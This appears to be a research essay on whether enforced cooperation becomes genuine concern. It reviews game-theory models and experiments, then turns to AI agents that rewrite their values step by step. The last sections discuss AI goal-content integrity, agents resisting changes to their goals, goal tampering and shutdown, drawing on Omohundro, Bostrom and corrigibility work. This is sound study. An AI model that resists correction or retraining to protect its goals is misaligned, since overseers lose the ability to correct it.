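| Best for both | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Moving from 0 to 0.4 lowers a player's payoff by 0.08 in every period from then on. In return, its partner moves from 0.4 to 0.5 in the next period. That adds 0.1 per period but starts one period later, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the player just breaks even. If the first step were any larger, later steps would eventually have to grow to justify it, and the path would exceed level 1.

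### Why the climb stops short

Each further step of the same size lowers a player's own payoff by more than the last. Near level c, a small step of size s lowers it by about cs per period, so the player needs its partner's next step to be at least cs/δ. While c is below δ, that next step can be smaller than s, and the path can level off. Above δ, every step would have to be larger than the one before it, which can't go on forever, so the limit in this example is δ.

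Lockwood and Thomas prove that cooperation stays below the efficient level whenever payoffs are smooth. Close to that level, players gain almost nothing from another joint step, but each can still save a substantial amount by holding back. Greater patience (a higher δ) narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Cooperation approaches a limit of 0.5 when δ = 0.5 and 0.95 when δ = 0.95. The loss in payoffs is proportionally smaller than the shortfall in cooperation, since players at 0.8 earn 96% of the maximum.

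The gap can disappear if payoffs are linear. Suppose each player in the donation game can give any fraction of 1 unit, and the partner receives three times the amount given. Giving then approaches the full unit if δ is above 1/3. With δ = 0.8, each player gives 58% of the unit in the first period, 83% in the second and 93% in the third. If δ is 1/3 or less, the players never give anything.

Selfish players would often do better if they could lower their cooperation levels. In the example with δ = 0.8, they could then start at level 1. A player that cheated would gain 0.5 once but lose 0.5 in every later period, because its partner would drop to zero. Lockwood and Thomas also find that letting players lower their levels by a small percentage supports more cooperation, because the harsher punishment outweighs the greater temptation to cheat.

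This puts the claim's third and fourth premises in tension. The fourth requires that agents don't reverse their concessions, but agents who can't reverse them have less to threaten each other with, which weakens the pressure that the third relies on. Lockwood and Thomas's players can't expel each other, but other groups might be able to, and that could restore the pressure even if they can't reduce their cooperation with the members who remain.

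### What could make a concession hard to reverse

Lockwood and Thomas argue that these results still hold if a concession can be reversed, as long as reversing it is very costly. They give disarmament as an example, because complex weapons may be difficult to rebuild once a country has destroyed them. Scrapping fishing boats can similarly make it harder to return to overfishing.

A country can easily reverse a tariff cut but may be unable to undo its effects. In a model of trade agreements by Chisik (1998), countries that lower their tariffs specialise and invest in capital useful only for trade with each other. Ending the relationship would then hurt them more, so they can sustain lower tariffs than before. The concessions in this model last because the countries' circumstances have changed, without either country having to care about the other.

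*Gradual Development and Rough Transition of Cooperation with Reference Dependence* (Onoda, 2023) models something closer to a change in values. Players can retreat at any time, but they get used to what they earn. Each player's reference point is a weighted average of its previous reference point and its latest payoff, and the player suffers an additional loss whenever its payoff falls below that point. If the two weights are equal, a player that starts with a reference point of 0 and earns 1 for two periods ends up with a reference point of 0.75. A payoff of 0 now hurts more than it would have at the start. This makes cheating less attractive, so the players can cooperate more, which raises their reference points again.

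The same attachment can also undo cooperation. If conditions worsen, players may cheat to avoid falling below the payoff they are used to. Onoda finds that cooperation then drops below its new long-run level and recovers only after reference points have fallen. The players become attached only to their own accustomed payoff, so α is 0 throughout.

### Starting small when agents can retreat

In other models, cooperating gradually limits the damage from a bad partner. In 1998, the biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt simulated a strategy called raise-the-stakes, which invests very little at first and then raises its investment slightly each time the partner matches or exceeds it. A partner that gives slightly less than it receives could exploit a strategy that never lowered its investment, so the predicted response is to match the partner's lower amount.

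Van den Bergh and Dewitte tested this with 57 students in *The robustness of the "Raise-The-Stakes" strategy*. In each round, a participant had 10 coins and could give any number of them to a partner, who received double. The partner was really a computer program. One version began by giving six coins and then copied the participant's previous gift, while the other gave one coin less than the participant had given.

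Participants tended to give more over time to the program that matched them and less to the one that undercut them. They usually reduced their gifts gradually instead of stopping at once. This protected them fairly well, since they earned 131.9 coins on average against the undercutting program, which earned 131.1. A warning that the network might transmit choices incorrectly made them less willing to raise their gifts. Unlike the simulated strategy, participants started well above the minimum.

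In economic models of starting small, a betrayal can end the relationship. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models a principal who sets the stakes in each period and an agent who cooperates or betrays. Only the agent knows how much it would gain from betrayal. Some agents would gain so much that they will betray sooner or later, and the principal wants them to do so while the stakes are low.

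The stakes have to rise slowly because an agent that intends to betray will otherwise wait until they are higher. Suppose an agent earns 1 per period from cooperating at full stakes and has a discount factor of δ = 0.9, so permanent cooperation is worth 10. If it could get 12 by betraying at full stakes, it won't cooperate forever. At a tenth of full stakes, betrayal brings it only 1.2. If it expects full stakes in the next period, it will cooperate now and betray then, for a total of 0.1 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.9. It prefers to betray immediately only if the stakes will rise by less than about 2% in the next period.

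Hua and Watson find that cooperation is viable whatever the mix of agents, as long as it starts small enough. *Starting Small and Commitment* reaches a similar conclusion for partnerships in which both sides have private information. But in these models, starting small only reveals what agents are already like. In the example above, even a completely selfish agent will cooperate forever if it could get only 8 from betrayal. The stakes rise because trust grows, and α can stay at 0 throughout.

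Starting with small tests of trust limits losses, but it also delays the larger gains from high trust. In an experiment in *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021), a sender earned 24 per period without trusting anyone. If the receiver defaulted, the sender got 20 after showing low trust and 0 after showing high trust. The study compared four versions of this game with versions that allowed only high trust or none. Gradual trust raised joint payoffs in just one of the four, where some receivers always defaulted and trust brought the sender relatively little. In the other three, most senders were willing to risk full trust anyway.

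A small start doesn't guarantee that cooperation will survive higher stakes. *One Step at a Time* (2020) discusses an experiment by James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson in which pairs played a prisoner's dilemma twice. Smaller stakes in the first round worked best overall, but cooperation was low when the stakes in the second round were high. Since that round was the last, participants had no future cooperation to protect.

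### A ratchet rule in the laboratory

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries submit new pledges every five years, and each pledge has to be more ambitious than the last. *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) compares a similar ratchet rule with letting people commit more often.

The 368 participants played in groups of four that stayed together for five rounds. In each round, everyone received 100 units of experimental money (60 units were worth 1 euro) and could contribute any amount to a common project. Each unit contributed paid 0.5 units to every member, including the contributor, so the group received 2 units in total but the contributor lost 0.5.

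Half of the treatments had a ratchet rule, under which nobody could contribute less than in the previous round. Gallier and colleagues also varied whether participants made one decision per round or split their contribution over five. Each one-decision treatment had 22 groups, and each five-decision treatment had 24. The table shows average contributions per person.

| Decisions per round | Ratchet rule | Round 1 | Round 5 | All rounds |
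|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| One | Yes | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Five | No | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Five | Yes | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

More frequent decisions nearly doubled contributions without the ratchet and slightly more than doubled them with it. The ratchet made contributions rise from round to round, but participants started so much lower that it brought no overall gain. Neither difference between contributions with and without the ratchet was statistically significant.

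These results don't show that ratchets never work. With one decision per round, the estimate is consistent with anything from a loss of about 12 units to a gain of about 6. Contributions were clearly higher with the ratchet by round 5, so it might have done better overall in a longer game if people had started at the same levels. But they might have started even lower, because the ratchet would have bound them for longer.

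The ratchet could discourage early generosity because it makes a large first contribution riskier. Suppose a participant contributes 50 in the first round and the others never contribute. Without the ratchet, the participant can stop after losing 25. With it, the participant has to give at least 50 in all five rounds and loses at least 125. Starting at 20 and staying there limits the loss to 50.

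Gallier and colleagues also ran simulations to find how much caution would cancel the benefit of a ratchet. They drew 1,000 groups from a population in which half of the agents never contributed and the other half were conditional cooperators. Conditional cooperators that had given less than the average of the others moved halfway up to that average, while those that had given more dropped to it unless the ratchet prevented this.

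In simulations where conditional cooperators began with random contributions between 0 and 100, the average contribution over all rounds was 11.2 without a ratchet and 27.1 with one. The advantage disappeared when cooperators under the ratchet began between 0 and 41 instead, which is 59% lower on average. In the laboratory, first-round contributions with one decision per round were 55% lower under the ratchet. The simulations don't explain that drop, because the researchers set the starting levels, but they show that a drop of this size is enough to offset most of the benefit.

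More frequent decisions made it less risky to contribute generously. Gallier and colleagues measured exploitation as the gap between a participant's contribution and the average of the other members' contributions. Without the ratchet, the middle half of these gaps spanned 35 units with one decision per round but only about 6 with five. Smaller gaps matter because participants reacted more strongly to being exploited than to exploiting others. In the one-decision treatment without a ratchet, those who had given more than the others cut their next contribution by 17.2 on average, while those who had given less raised theirs by 6.2. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001), in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, had already suggested that small commitments might help by protecting contributors from free-riders.

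In the five-decision treatments, participants couldn't withdraw anything they had given earlier in the same round. But each instalment was small, averaging 17.7 for the first and 7.7 for the fifth without the ratchet, and participants could stop at any point. So irreversible steps seem compatible with cooperation if they are small and don't oblige anyone to keep giving.

### From pledges to values

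All of this concerns what agents do or promise, and a rule can maintain their behavior without changing their values. In the last round of the one-decision treatment with a ratchet, participants gave 35.6, only about 3 more than the rule required. Because the other 32 or so were required, we can infer little from them about how much participants cared about their group by then.

Lockwood and Thomas's example can be translated into values. An agent with no future to consider would choose a level of cooperation equal to its α. The path from 0.4 towards 0.8 could therefore describe two agents whose concern for each other grows, provided that they can see each other's α and that α can't fall.

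But agents whose values had changed would no longer evaluate the next step as selfish players do. Suppose both agents are at α = 0.5 and one considers moving from level 0.5 to 0.6, which would lower its own payoff by 0.055 and raise its partner's by 0.1. A selfish player would count only the loss. The agent with α = 0.5 also values its partner's gain, at 0.05, so the step leaves it only 0.005 worse off by its own standards. If its partner then takes the same step, the agent values that at 0.0725. The agent therefore has almost no temptation to hold back, so the limit of 0.8 need not apply.

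Such an agent has no incentive to retreat either. Dropping to 0.4 would raise its own payoff by 0.045 but lower its partner's by 0.1, which it counts as a loss of 0.05. To this extent, a genuine concession would be self-enforcing.

It is still unclear what keeps α at 0.5. Under selection, concern can decline even if no individual changes its mind, because selfish newcomers can outcompete those who care. Further training could also weaken a motive that earlier training strengthened. Deliberate self-modification might be more durable if an agent judges later changes by its newly adopted values.

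## Does cooperation under threat become intrinsic?

An agent that keeps its concessions may still have changed only its behavior. To test whether the threat of exclusion has changed its values too, we can check whether it helps when nobody is watching, when the threat has ended, and when the recipient can offer nothing in return. Passing one test isn't enough, because a member might help its group in secret because it needs the group to survive, or keep contributing after a threat ends because it expects a new one. Self-interest doesn't easily explain a gift to a passive stranger, but the giver may be following a rule about sharing rather than valuing the stranger's payoff.

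### Why hidden help can be selfish

*Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) models two partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating in a round means giving up c to provide the partner with b, so mutual cooperation earns each of them b − c. Another round follows with probability w, so the partnership lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average and is worth V = (b − c)/(1 − w) to each partner.

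Suppose the partner is about to fall ill or go bankrupt, which would end the cooperation. Without help, it stays available with probability w. The agent can raise this probability by Δw if it gives up a, once. If the partner drops out anyway, the agent finds an equally good replacement with probability f. Its expected payoffs are

without helping: wV + (1 − w)fV

with helping: (w + Δw)V + (1 − w − Δw)fV − a

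Subtracting the first from the second leaves (1 − f)ΔwV − a, so hidden help pays when

(1 − f) · Δw · (b − c)/(1 − w) > a

With b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.3 and a = 1, V is about 2.86. If the agent has no chance of finding a replacement (f = 0), help must raise the partner's chance of staying available by more than 0.35. At f = 0.5, help must raise that chance by more than 0.7, which is impossible because the chance is already 0.3 without help.

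A completely selfish agent would provide this help even if nobody saw or repaid it. Barclay calls the agent's interest in its partner's wellbeing a stake. People have the same kind of stake in a tree that shades them, so they have a reason to protect it even though the tree cannot know who did.

Barclay then lets the partner and the possible replacement see whether the agent helps. If it doesn't, there is a probability d that they treat this as a defection and stop cooperating with it for good. Help now pays when

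[(1 − f)Δw + d(w + (1 − w)f)] · (b − c)/(1 − w) > a

The table uses the same numbers as before, with d = 0.5, and shows the amount by which help must raise the partner's chance of staying available.

| Chance of a replacement (f) | Hidden help pays if Δw is above | Observed help pays if Δw is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | never pays | 0.05 |

An agent that can easily find a new partner has less reason to save the old one. But if others are watching, it has more reason to look helpful, because one of them may be its next partner. This concern for reputation outweighs the agent's reduced stake in its old partner when d is greater than Δw/(1 − w), the fraction of the partner's risk that the help removes. Competition for partners can therefore make agents help more when they are watched and less in private.

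There is evidence for both effects. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022), 1,039 people in the United States and Japan played a trust game. Those who thought that people around them could easily find new partners reciprocated more and punished less. Barclay cites experiments with A. Pleasant in which participants could secretly help someone they had played with. They paid to keep a cooperative partner in the game, but were less willing to do so if a good alternative was available. They were not especially willing to pay to increase the partner's earnings, which looks much more like a stake in the partner than a positive α.

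The model also suggests that hidden help is the most informative test of concern when the helper could easily do without the person it helps. If staying available is worth V to the partner as well, an agent with a weight of α on that partner gains an extra αΔwV from helping, even if it can replace the partner. With f = 0.5 and Δw = 0.5, a selfish agent refuses to help, while an agent with α above 0.2 helps. If a replacement is certain, the agent helps only if α is above 0.7.

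A stake may still explain how real concern evolved. Barclay suggests it could be why friends who begin by exchanging favours can come to care deeply about each other and stop keeping track. Natural selection might have favoured people who care about long-term partners over people who recalculate each partner's value. If so, unselfish concern evolved over many generations because it benefited the people who had it, rather than through a change of heart in any individual.

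The effect of exclusion on unobserved help also depends on what an agent is excluded from. In a market with many partners, everyone is replaceable, so an agent loses little if one partner drops it. An agent that depends on a single group loses much more if expelled, and it also has more reason to protect the group when nobody is looking.

### What happens when the threat ends

*Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) tested this threat on 128 students in groups of 16. In each of 15 periods, everyone received 10 experimental dollars and could contribute any amount of it to a group account. Each dollar contributed paid 0.2 dollars to every member, so the group received 3.2 dollars but the contributor lost 0.8.

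In some versions, members could vote to expel someone after each period except the last. If at least half voted against a person, that person spent the remaining periods in a separate group with only 5 dollars per period. Everyone who had voted for a successful expulsion paid 0.25 dollars.

Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67% of the available money in the first period to 8% in the last. When the same participants then played with expulsion, they started at 83% and were contributing nearly 98% by the twelfth period. Groups expelled 4.5 people on average, always the lowest contributors or those just above them. Members who received some votes, but too few to expel them, usually contributed more in the next period.

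In the last period, with no vote to follow, contributions fell sharply. Other participants played the expulsion game twice. The second time, everyone still in the main group contributed everything in periods 10 to 13, and groups expelled fewer people. But the last-period drop was larger the second time in all four sessions, as Cinyabuguma and colleagues report in their 2004 working paper. More experience of cooperating under threat had made people better at avoiding expulsion, but no more willing to cooperate when the threat was gone.

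In a full group, contributing a dollar lowers the contributor's payoff by $0.80 and raises the other 15 members' payoffs by $3 in total, so anyone with an α above about 0.27 towards each of the others would contribute everything in the last period, whatever the rest did. Few participants can have had that much unconditional concern by the end. Many may still have cared about members who cooperated, but stopped contributing because they expected the others to stop.

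This second explanation is less convincing because cooperation does not always collapse at the end. Cinyabuguma and colleagues compare their results with experiments in which groups could talk beforehand or cooperative people could choose each other as partners. Those groups cooperated about as much as the groups with expulsion until the second-to-last period, but their contributions then fell much less. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that relying on threats kept members from learning to trust each other. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed, but the comparison suggests that expulsion can crowd out cooperation that would continue after the threat ends.

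The threat of expulsion also depended on some participants being willing to pay to punish free-riders, or on others thinking they might be. Nobody gains money by paying to expel someone just before the last period, because selfish members would contribute nothing in that period anyway. If everyone knew that all the others were selfish, they would not expect an expulsion then, so they would have no reason to contribute in the period before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

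A follow-up, *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, allowed only one expulsion vote, after the fifth of 15 rounds. One version added a vote after the tenth round on punishing the remaining members. This raised contributions before that second vote, so people were again responding to an upcoming threat.

### Habits carried into other situations

*Habits of Virtue* (Peysakhovich and Rand, 2016) provides the best evidence that incentives can affect unrewarded behaviour. Peysakhovich and Rand randomly assigned 96 participants to one of two environments. In one, pairs played prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round after each, so cooperation could be profitable. In the other, the chance was 1/8 and defecting against a cooperator earned more, so cooperation couldn't be sustained. After about 50 rounds, everyone played a series of anonymous one-shot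 games.

In one of these, the dictator game, a participant divides 100 units of money with someone who has no say. Those from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7% on average, compared with 9.5% for the others. Differences in earnings don't explain the gap, because Peysakhovich and Rand adjusted the starting payments, and participants from the cooperative environment had slightly less.

Participants might still have been generous because their earlier partners had treated them well. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore ran another version online with 237 people, in which the recipients had not taken part in the earlier games. Even though participants knew this, those from the cooperative environment still gave more, 27.4% compared with 16.5%. This result meets the hardest test, since the recipients were strangers who could offer nothing in return.

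What had changed is less clear. A rise in α that stops short of 1 can't explain the extra giving, just as it can't explain the divisions that Debove and colleagues modelled. Peysakhovich and Rand propose that people turn behaviour that usually benefits them into a norm about what is appropriate. In a second experiment, with 122 participants, those from the cooperative environment were also more willing to pay to punish selfishness towards others, which fits a norm better than simple generosity.

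The effect appeared mainly among people who relied on intuition. Peysakhovich and Rand gave participants three puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. Among the 65 who got at least one wrong, the earlier environment clearly affected how much they gave. It had no significant effect on the 31 who got all three right, although a modest effect could go undetected in such a small group. The experiment also had no neutral condition, so the difference may have arisen because the other environment made people more selfish, not because the cooperative one made them more generous.

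In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) had groups play two identical public goods games, with an institution enforcing cooperation in only one. Contributions rose in both. In the 2017 working-paper version, Engl and colleagues put this spillover at up to 30 to 40% of the institution's direct effect, and found that participants became more willing to cooperate even with strangers. When the experimenters imposed the institution, the spillover neither grew nor faded over time, whereas a ratchet would require growth. Enforcement also continued in the first game throughout, so these results don't show whether cooperation would last after a threat ends.

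Later evidence suggests such habits can fade quickly. In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018) had 168 people play 25 rounds of long games and 25 rounds of short ones, in either order. When people switched from long games to short ones, cooperation fell only from 48% to 40% at first, but declined further as they adjusted. People who began with the short games were also fairly cooperative at first, perhaps because they brought habits from daily life.

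Participants also played a dictator game before and after the long and short games. If the most recent games had shaped their generosity, those who finished with the long games should have given more at the end. They gave 18.95 out of 100, while those who finished with the short games gave 19.58. Both groups had given about 25 at the start. Everyone experienced both environments, so this isn't a direct replication of *Habits of Virtue*, and the effects may have cancelled out. If they did, a habit that another 25 rounds can undo would be a weak basis for lasting concern.

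Arechar and colleagues also compared people who had given something in the first dictator game with people who had given nothing. The givers cooperated more in the short games, but the two groups cooperated equally in the long ones. So when cooperation is in people's interest, it is hard to tell from their behavior who would cooperate without a reward.

Generosity may decline even when the environment stays the same. *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games* (Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann, 2017) reports an experiment in which the same people faced the same decisions on several occasions. Many choices were generous at first, but by the last occasion most were consistent with pure selfishness. The researchers suggest that participants felt less pressure to please the experimenters, or felt that their earlier generosity entitled them to be selfish. The first explanation would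 mean that some of the initial generosity was never intrinsic.

### When enforced norms become values

Laboratory sessions may simply be too short to change anyone's values. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, model the process over generations instead. To internalise a norm, in their sense, is to treat following it as an end in itself. Agents decide whether to contribute to collective action and whether to punish free-riders. In simplified form, each one maximises

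(1 − η) × own material payoff + η × (value the norm places on its actions)

where η is an inherited tendency to internalise norms. If the norm gives contributing a value of v, an agent that faces no punishment contributes as long as this lowers its material payoff by less than ηv/(1 − η). With η = 0.3 and v = 0.5, the limit is about 0.21.

An agent that has internalised a norm helps even in secret and after the threat has ended. But its willingness to contribute doesn't depend on how much others gain. It would contribute just as readily if nobody benefited, whereas an agent with a positive α would not. An internalised norm can therefore sustain cooperation without rewards, but the agent values compliance rather than other people's payoffs.

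Gavrilets and Richerson find that internalisation evolves under a wide range of conditions, and much more easily when the norm promotes punishing free-riders. Norms that promote only contributions aren't effective. Most agents internalise norms to an intermediate degree, but a few will make extreme sacrifices for their group and others are immune to norms.

Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, reproduce the model and explain why punishment matters. Each group has 16 members, whose η starts between 0 and 0.05. Within a group, selection always favours lower η, because agents that follow costly norms earn less, but groups with more cooperation are more likely to survive and multiply. An agent that has internalised a norm of contributing helps its group but can be exploited by free-riders. One that has internalised a norm of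 punishing makes free-riding unprofitable, so even selfish members contribute.

Cooperation evolves reliably when the norm gives contributing and punishing a value of 0.5 each. When the value of contributing is raised to 1, only about 3% of agents cooperate. Kido and Takezawa suggest that agents who internalise such a strong norm contribute whatever others do. Free-riders then exploit them, and the tendency to internalise dies out.

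In successful populations, some members have strongly internalised the norm of punishing, while the others are selfish and contribute only to avoid punishment. The threat of punishment does sustain cooperation, but the agents whose values have changed are mainly the punishers. This is nearly the reverse of the claim about exclusion.

A similar division appears when agents can often escape detection. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman, 2021) simulates groups that withhold shared benefits from members they catch defecting, but half of all actions go unobserved. Agents know how likely they are to be seen. Some types defect when it is safe, while "norm internalizers" do whatever most of their group does, even when nobody is watching.

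Internalisers never became a majority. Their average share ranged from almost zero to about a third. They raised cooperation mainly by changing how others behaved, and their effect was largest when they made up about 10% of the population. Groups with many internalisers tended towards either very high or very low cooperation, which gave cooperative groups a larger advantage over other groups. Internalisers also helped cooperation recover from low levels and made periods of high cooperation last longer. A group can thus be highly cooperative even when most of its members would defect if they could do so safely.

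### Whether other agents would change in the same way

Much of this depends on features of human psychology. One is the discomfort of acting against one's own attitudes. *Modelling social norms* describes a model by Gavrilets in which this discomfort gradually changes the attitudes themselves. Leaving out the influence of peers and authorities, a person's attitude y moves towards their action x:

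new y = y + r(x − y)

Suppose someone starts with no personal commitment to cooperating (y = 0) but cooperates fully under threat (x = 1). If r = 0.1, their commitment reaches 0.65 after ten rounds and 0.88 after twenty. This is very close to the process in the claim about exclusion. The process also works in reverse, so a person who has to defect for long enough will come to approve of defecting.

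A capable, self-interested agent can have r = 0, in which case y stays at 0 no matter how long the threat lasts. An agent that worked out its best action from scratch each time would resemble an extreme version of Peysakhovich and Rand's more reflective participants, whose giving didn't clearly depend on the games they had played before.

Conformity may be another peculiarly human trait. Kido and Takezawa find that a tendency to copy the majority doesn't evolve from scratch in their cooperation game. But if the population already has this tendency because it was useful elsewhere, cooperation evolves under a much wider range of norms. People also seem to acquire norms very readily. Odouard and colleagues cite research in which young children treated actions they had only seen as rules and enforced them on others. An agent without these tendencies might need much stronger pressure to internalise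 a norm, or might never do so.

Something similar may also happen in other agents. *How we learn social norms* suggests that a person can store a new norm as a default for uncertain situations. DiGiovanni and colleagues' work on complexity costs suggests that any agent with limited memory or time might benefit from doing the same. An artificial system that learns from feedback could keep cooperating in situations where it no longer benefits, without feeling any discomfort about its attitudes. But such a default lasts only until the agent learns that it can do better by defecting, as many of Arechar and colleagues' participants learned in the short games.

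Groups could try to select partners who find cooperation rewarding in itself. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* argues that even self-interested agents can have reason to prefer such partners, but that motives are hard to display, so reliable signals must require some sacrifice. Barclay points to a less demanding source of evidence, which is help given in private and discovered by accident. This works only if the helper didn't arrange the discovery, and an agent that understood the test would have a reason to arrange it.

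## Agents that rewrite their own values step by step

If an agent could rewrite its own goals and show others the result, it could choose to care about the group and invite inspection, as the paperclip maximiser did. It would not need to stage secret acts of kindness. In this version of the claim, exclusion changes a single agent's values directly, without generations of selection or years of habit.

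### When a change of values pays

Because a rational agent judges new values by its old ones, it will normally rewrite them only under three conditions:

1. It expects the change to leave it better off by its present values.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Others can at least partly observe what it values.

The first condition would be enough alone, but it rarely holds without the other two. It can hold because others may react to an agent's goal itself, not just to its behaviour. If they reacted only to behaviour, a paperclip maximiser that could get more paperclips through kindness could behave kindly and keep its goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a hypothetical case in which a more intelligent agent can read a machine's source code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If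 the penalty for disobedience is destruction, planting trees without changing its goal would not save a paperclip maximiser.

How much an agent changes its values depends on the agents around it. An agent far more powerful than all others doesn't need to please them, so it keeps its values. An agent with a few strong peers will probably make some changes. Agents change most when many equals compete for the means of survival, falling slightly behind is fatal, everyone has the same technology and nobody can organise a truce. Suppose each agent devotes a fraction p of its concern to being an attractive partner, and better partners get more resources. An agent at 50% then loses out to one at 51%, and p climbs towards 100%.

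A classroom example shows where such a contest leads. A wizard offers to free 70% of a starving city's residents from the need to eat, and will choose those who injure themselves the most. Residents compete by injuring themselves more and more severely, until surviving is barely better than dying. All the residents would gain by agreeing on a limit, and the agents would likewise gain if they could cap p. But each agent would be tempted to exceed the cap in a way that only one valued neighbour could see.

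As in the paperclip story, p can be high without α being high, because an aversion to breaking promises or a readiness to fight a partner's enemies can be as attractive as concern.

### Why agents usually protect their goals

The standard view in AI safety is that capable agents will resist changes to their goals. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) described this as one of several tendencies that almost any advanced system would have unless its designers counteracted them. Omohundro's example is a chess robot that refuses to be changed to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this tendency goal-content integrity and considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can copy itself, so losing one copy may do little harm to its goals, while changing those goals might do much more.

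*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* argues that if greater intelligence led a machine to decide that paperclips are a silly thing to want, the machine was never a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim.

Both Omohundro and Bostrom allow exceptions, and these include the cases that matter here. Bostrom lists four:

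- Others can see an agent's goals and use them to predict its conduct, so it changes them to make a better impression.
- Others have preferences about what the agent wants, and it has reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
- The agent already wants to have different goals, such as more compassionate ones.
- Part of its goal system takes up more storage than it is worth.

To make a good impression, an agent could adopt honouring its commitments as a goal in its own right, an example that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also uses. This would make the agent reliable without making it care about anyone.

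Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) comes closest to the claim about exclusion. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products as one of its own goals. A defeated army of machines would rather keep some of its goals than lose everything, and a criminal system might add respect for the law to its values to stay out of prison. These are concessions under threat. In most circumstances, Omohundro expects systems to work hard to protect their goals.

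Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a version of the argument for goal preservation. Their agents can choose a new utility function along with each action, and they compare three ways of evaluating the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever values it will have then.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its current values, but assumes that its later choices will follow its current policy whatever it does to itself.
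- A "realistic" agent uses its current values and correctly predicts how a changed self would behave.

Suppose a chess program discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to the maximum whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would exploit the bug and then have no further reason to win. An ignorant agent would be indifferent, so it may do the same by accident. A realistic agent would decline because its future self would play worse chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of a realistic agent acts optimally according to the original values.

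The proof assumes that what an agent experiences cannot depend on how it has modified itself. A group that inspects its members' values and expels the selfish ones violates that assumption. The theorem therefore shows that a foresighted agent keeps its goals when nobody inspects them, which is consistent with the exceptions Omohundro and Bostrom describe.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines an incentive for "goal tampering" in a way that also covers agents under observation. An agent's goal creates this incentive if the agent's best choices would be different in a world where changing the goal could never leave the agent better off, by its current goal, than keeping it. By this definition, a harsh enough threat of exclusion could create the incentive in almost any agent, even one whose goal has nothing to do with its own values.

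### Ten small steps

The discussion so far covers a single decision, but the claim is about a series of small ones. Together, they can change an agent's values much more than it would have agreed to at the start.

Suppose an agent divides one unit of a resource between itself and another party, and maximises

ln(own share) + α × ln(other's share)

Because of the logarithms, each additional amount is worth less to someone who already has a lot. The agent does best by keeping a share of 1/(1 + α), which is everything when α = 0 and half when α = 1. Its original values count only its own share, so by those values, moving from α = 0 to α = 1 lowers its utility by ln 2, or about 0.693. It would refuse any payment below that amount for making the move in a single step.

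Now suppose the group asks for ten increases of 0.1 instead. It pays 0.10 for the first and 0.03 for each of the others, and these payments add the same amount to the agent's utility whatever its α. A short-sighted agent compares each payment with what it loses by the values it holds at that moment. For a step that starts at α (above 0), the loss is

(1 + α) × ln[(1.1 + α)/(1 + α)] − α × ln[(α + 0.1)/α]

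The table shows five of the ten steps.

| Step | Loss by values held before the step | Payment | Total loss by original values | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.03 | 0.182 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.262 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.470 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.693 | 0.37 |

Each payment exceeds the loss beside it, so the agent accepts all ten. It ends up caring about the other party as much as itself, in return for a total of 0.37. This is a little over half of what it would have demanded for the same change under its original values.

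The later losses are small because, as in the effort game, a slight departure from an agent's best choice barely matters to it. A selfish agent starts out keeping everything and has no concern for the other party to offset what it gives up. It therefore loses more in the first step than in the other nine combined, which suggests that a group would need its strongest threat at the beginning.

The ten losses add up to about 0.17, and taking a hundred steps of 0.01 instead would reduce the total to about 0.03. These totals are only illustrative, because the agent has a different utility function at each step and no version of it loses 0.17 by its own standards. The individual comparisons are sound, and so is the comparison between 0.37 and 0.693, because it uses the original values throughout.

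Small steps in the other direction also reduce the agent's utility very little. Once it has reached α = 1, moving back to 0.9 lowers its utility by only about 0.003 by its new values. Someone who gave it 0.04 per step could lead it back to 0.1. A short-sighted agent's values can therefore shift back, drifting towards whatever the current bidder wants, and a group that the agent had come to care about would have to keep outbidding everyone else.

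All this assumes that the agent has a single, exact α. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that no single utility function can capture the many perspectives and values that AI systems absorb from human texts. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the related point that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals taken together. The same could be true of preserving values. An AI system whose motives already include some concern for others might not start at the edge, and its first concession could then be as easy as the later ones.

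### Fences on the slope

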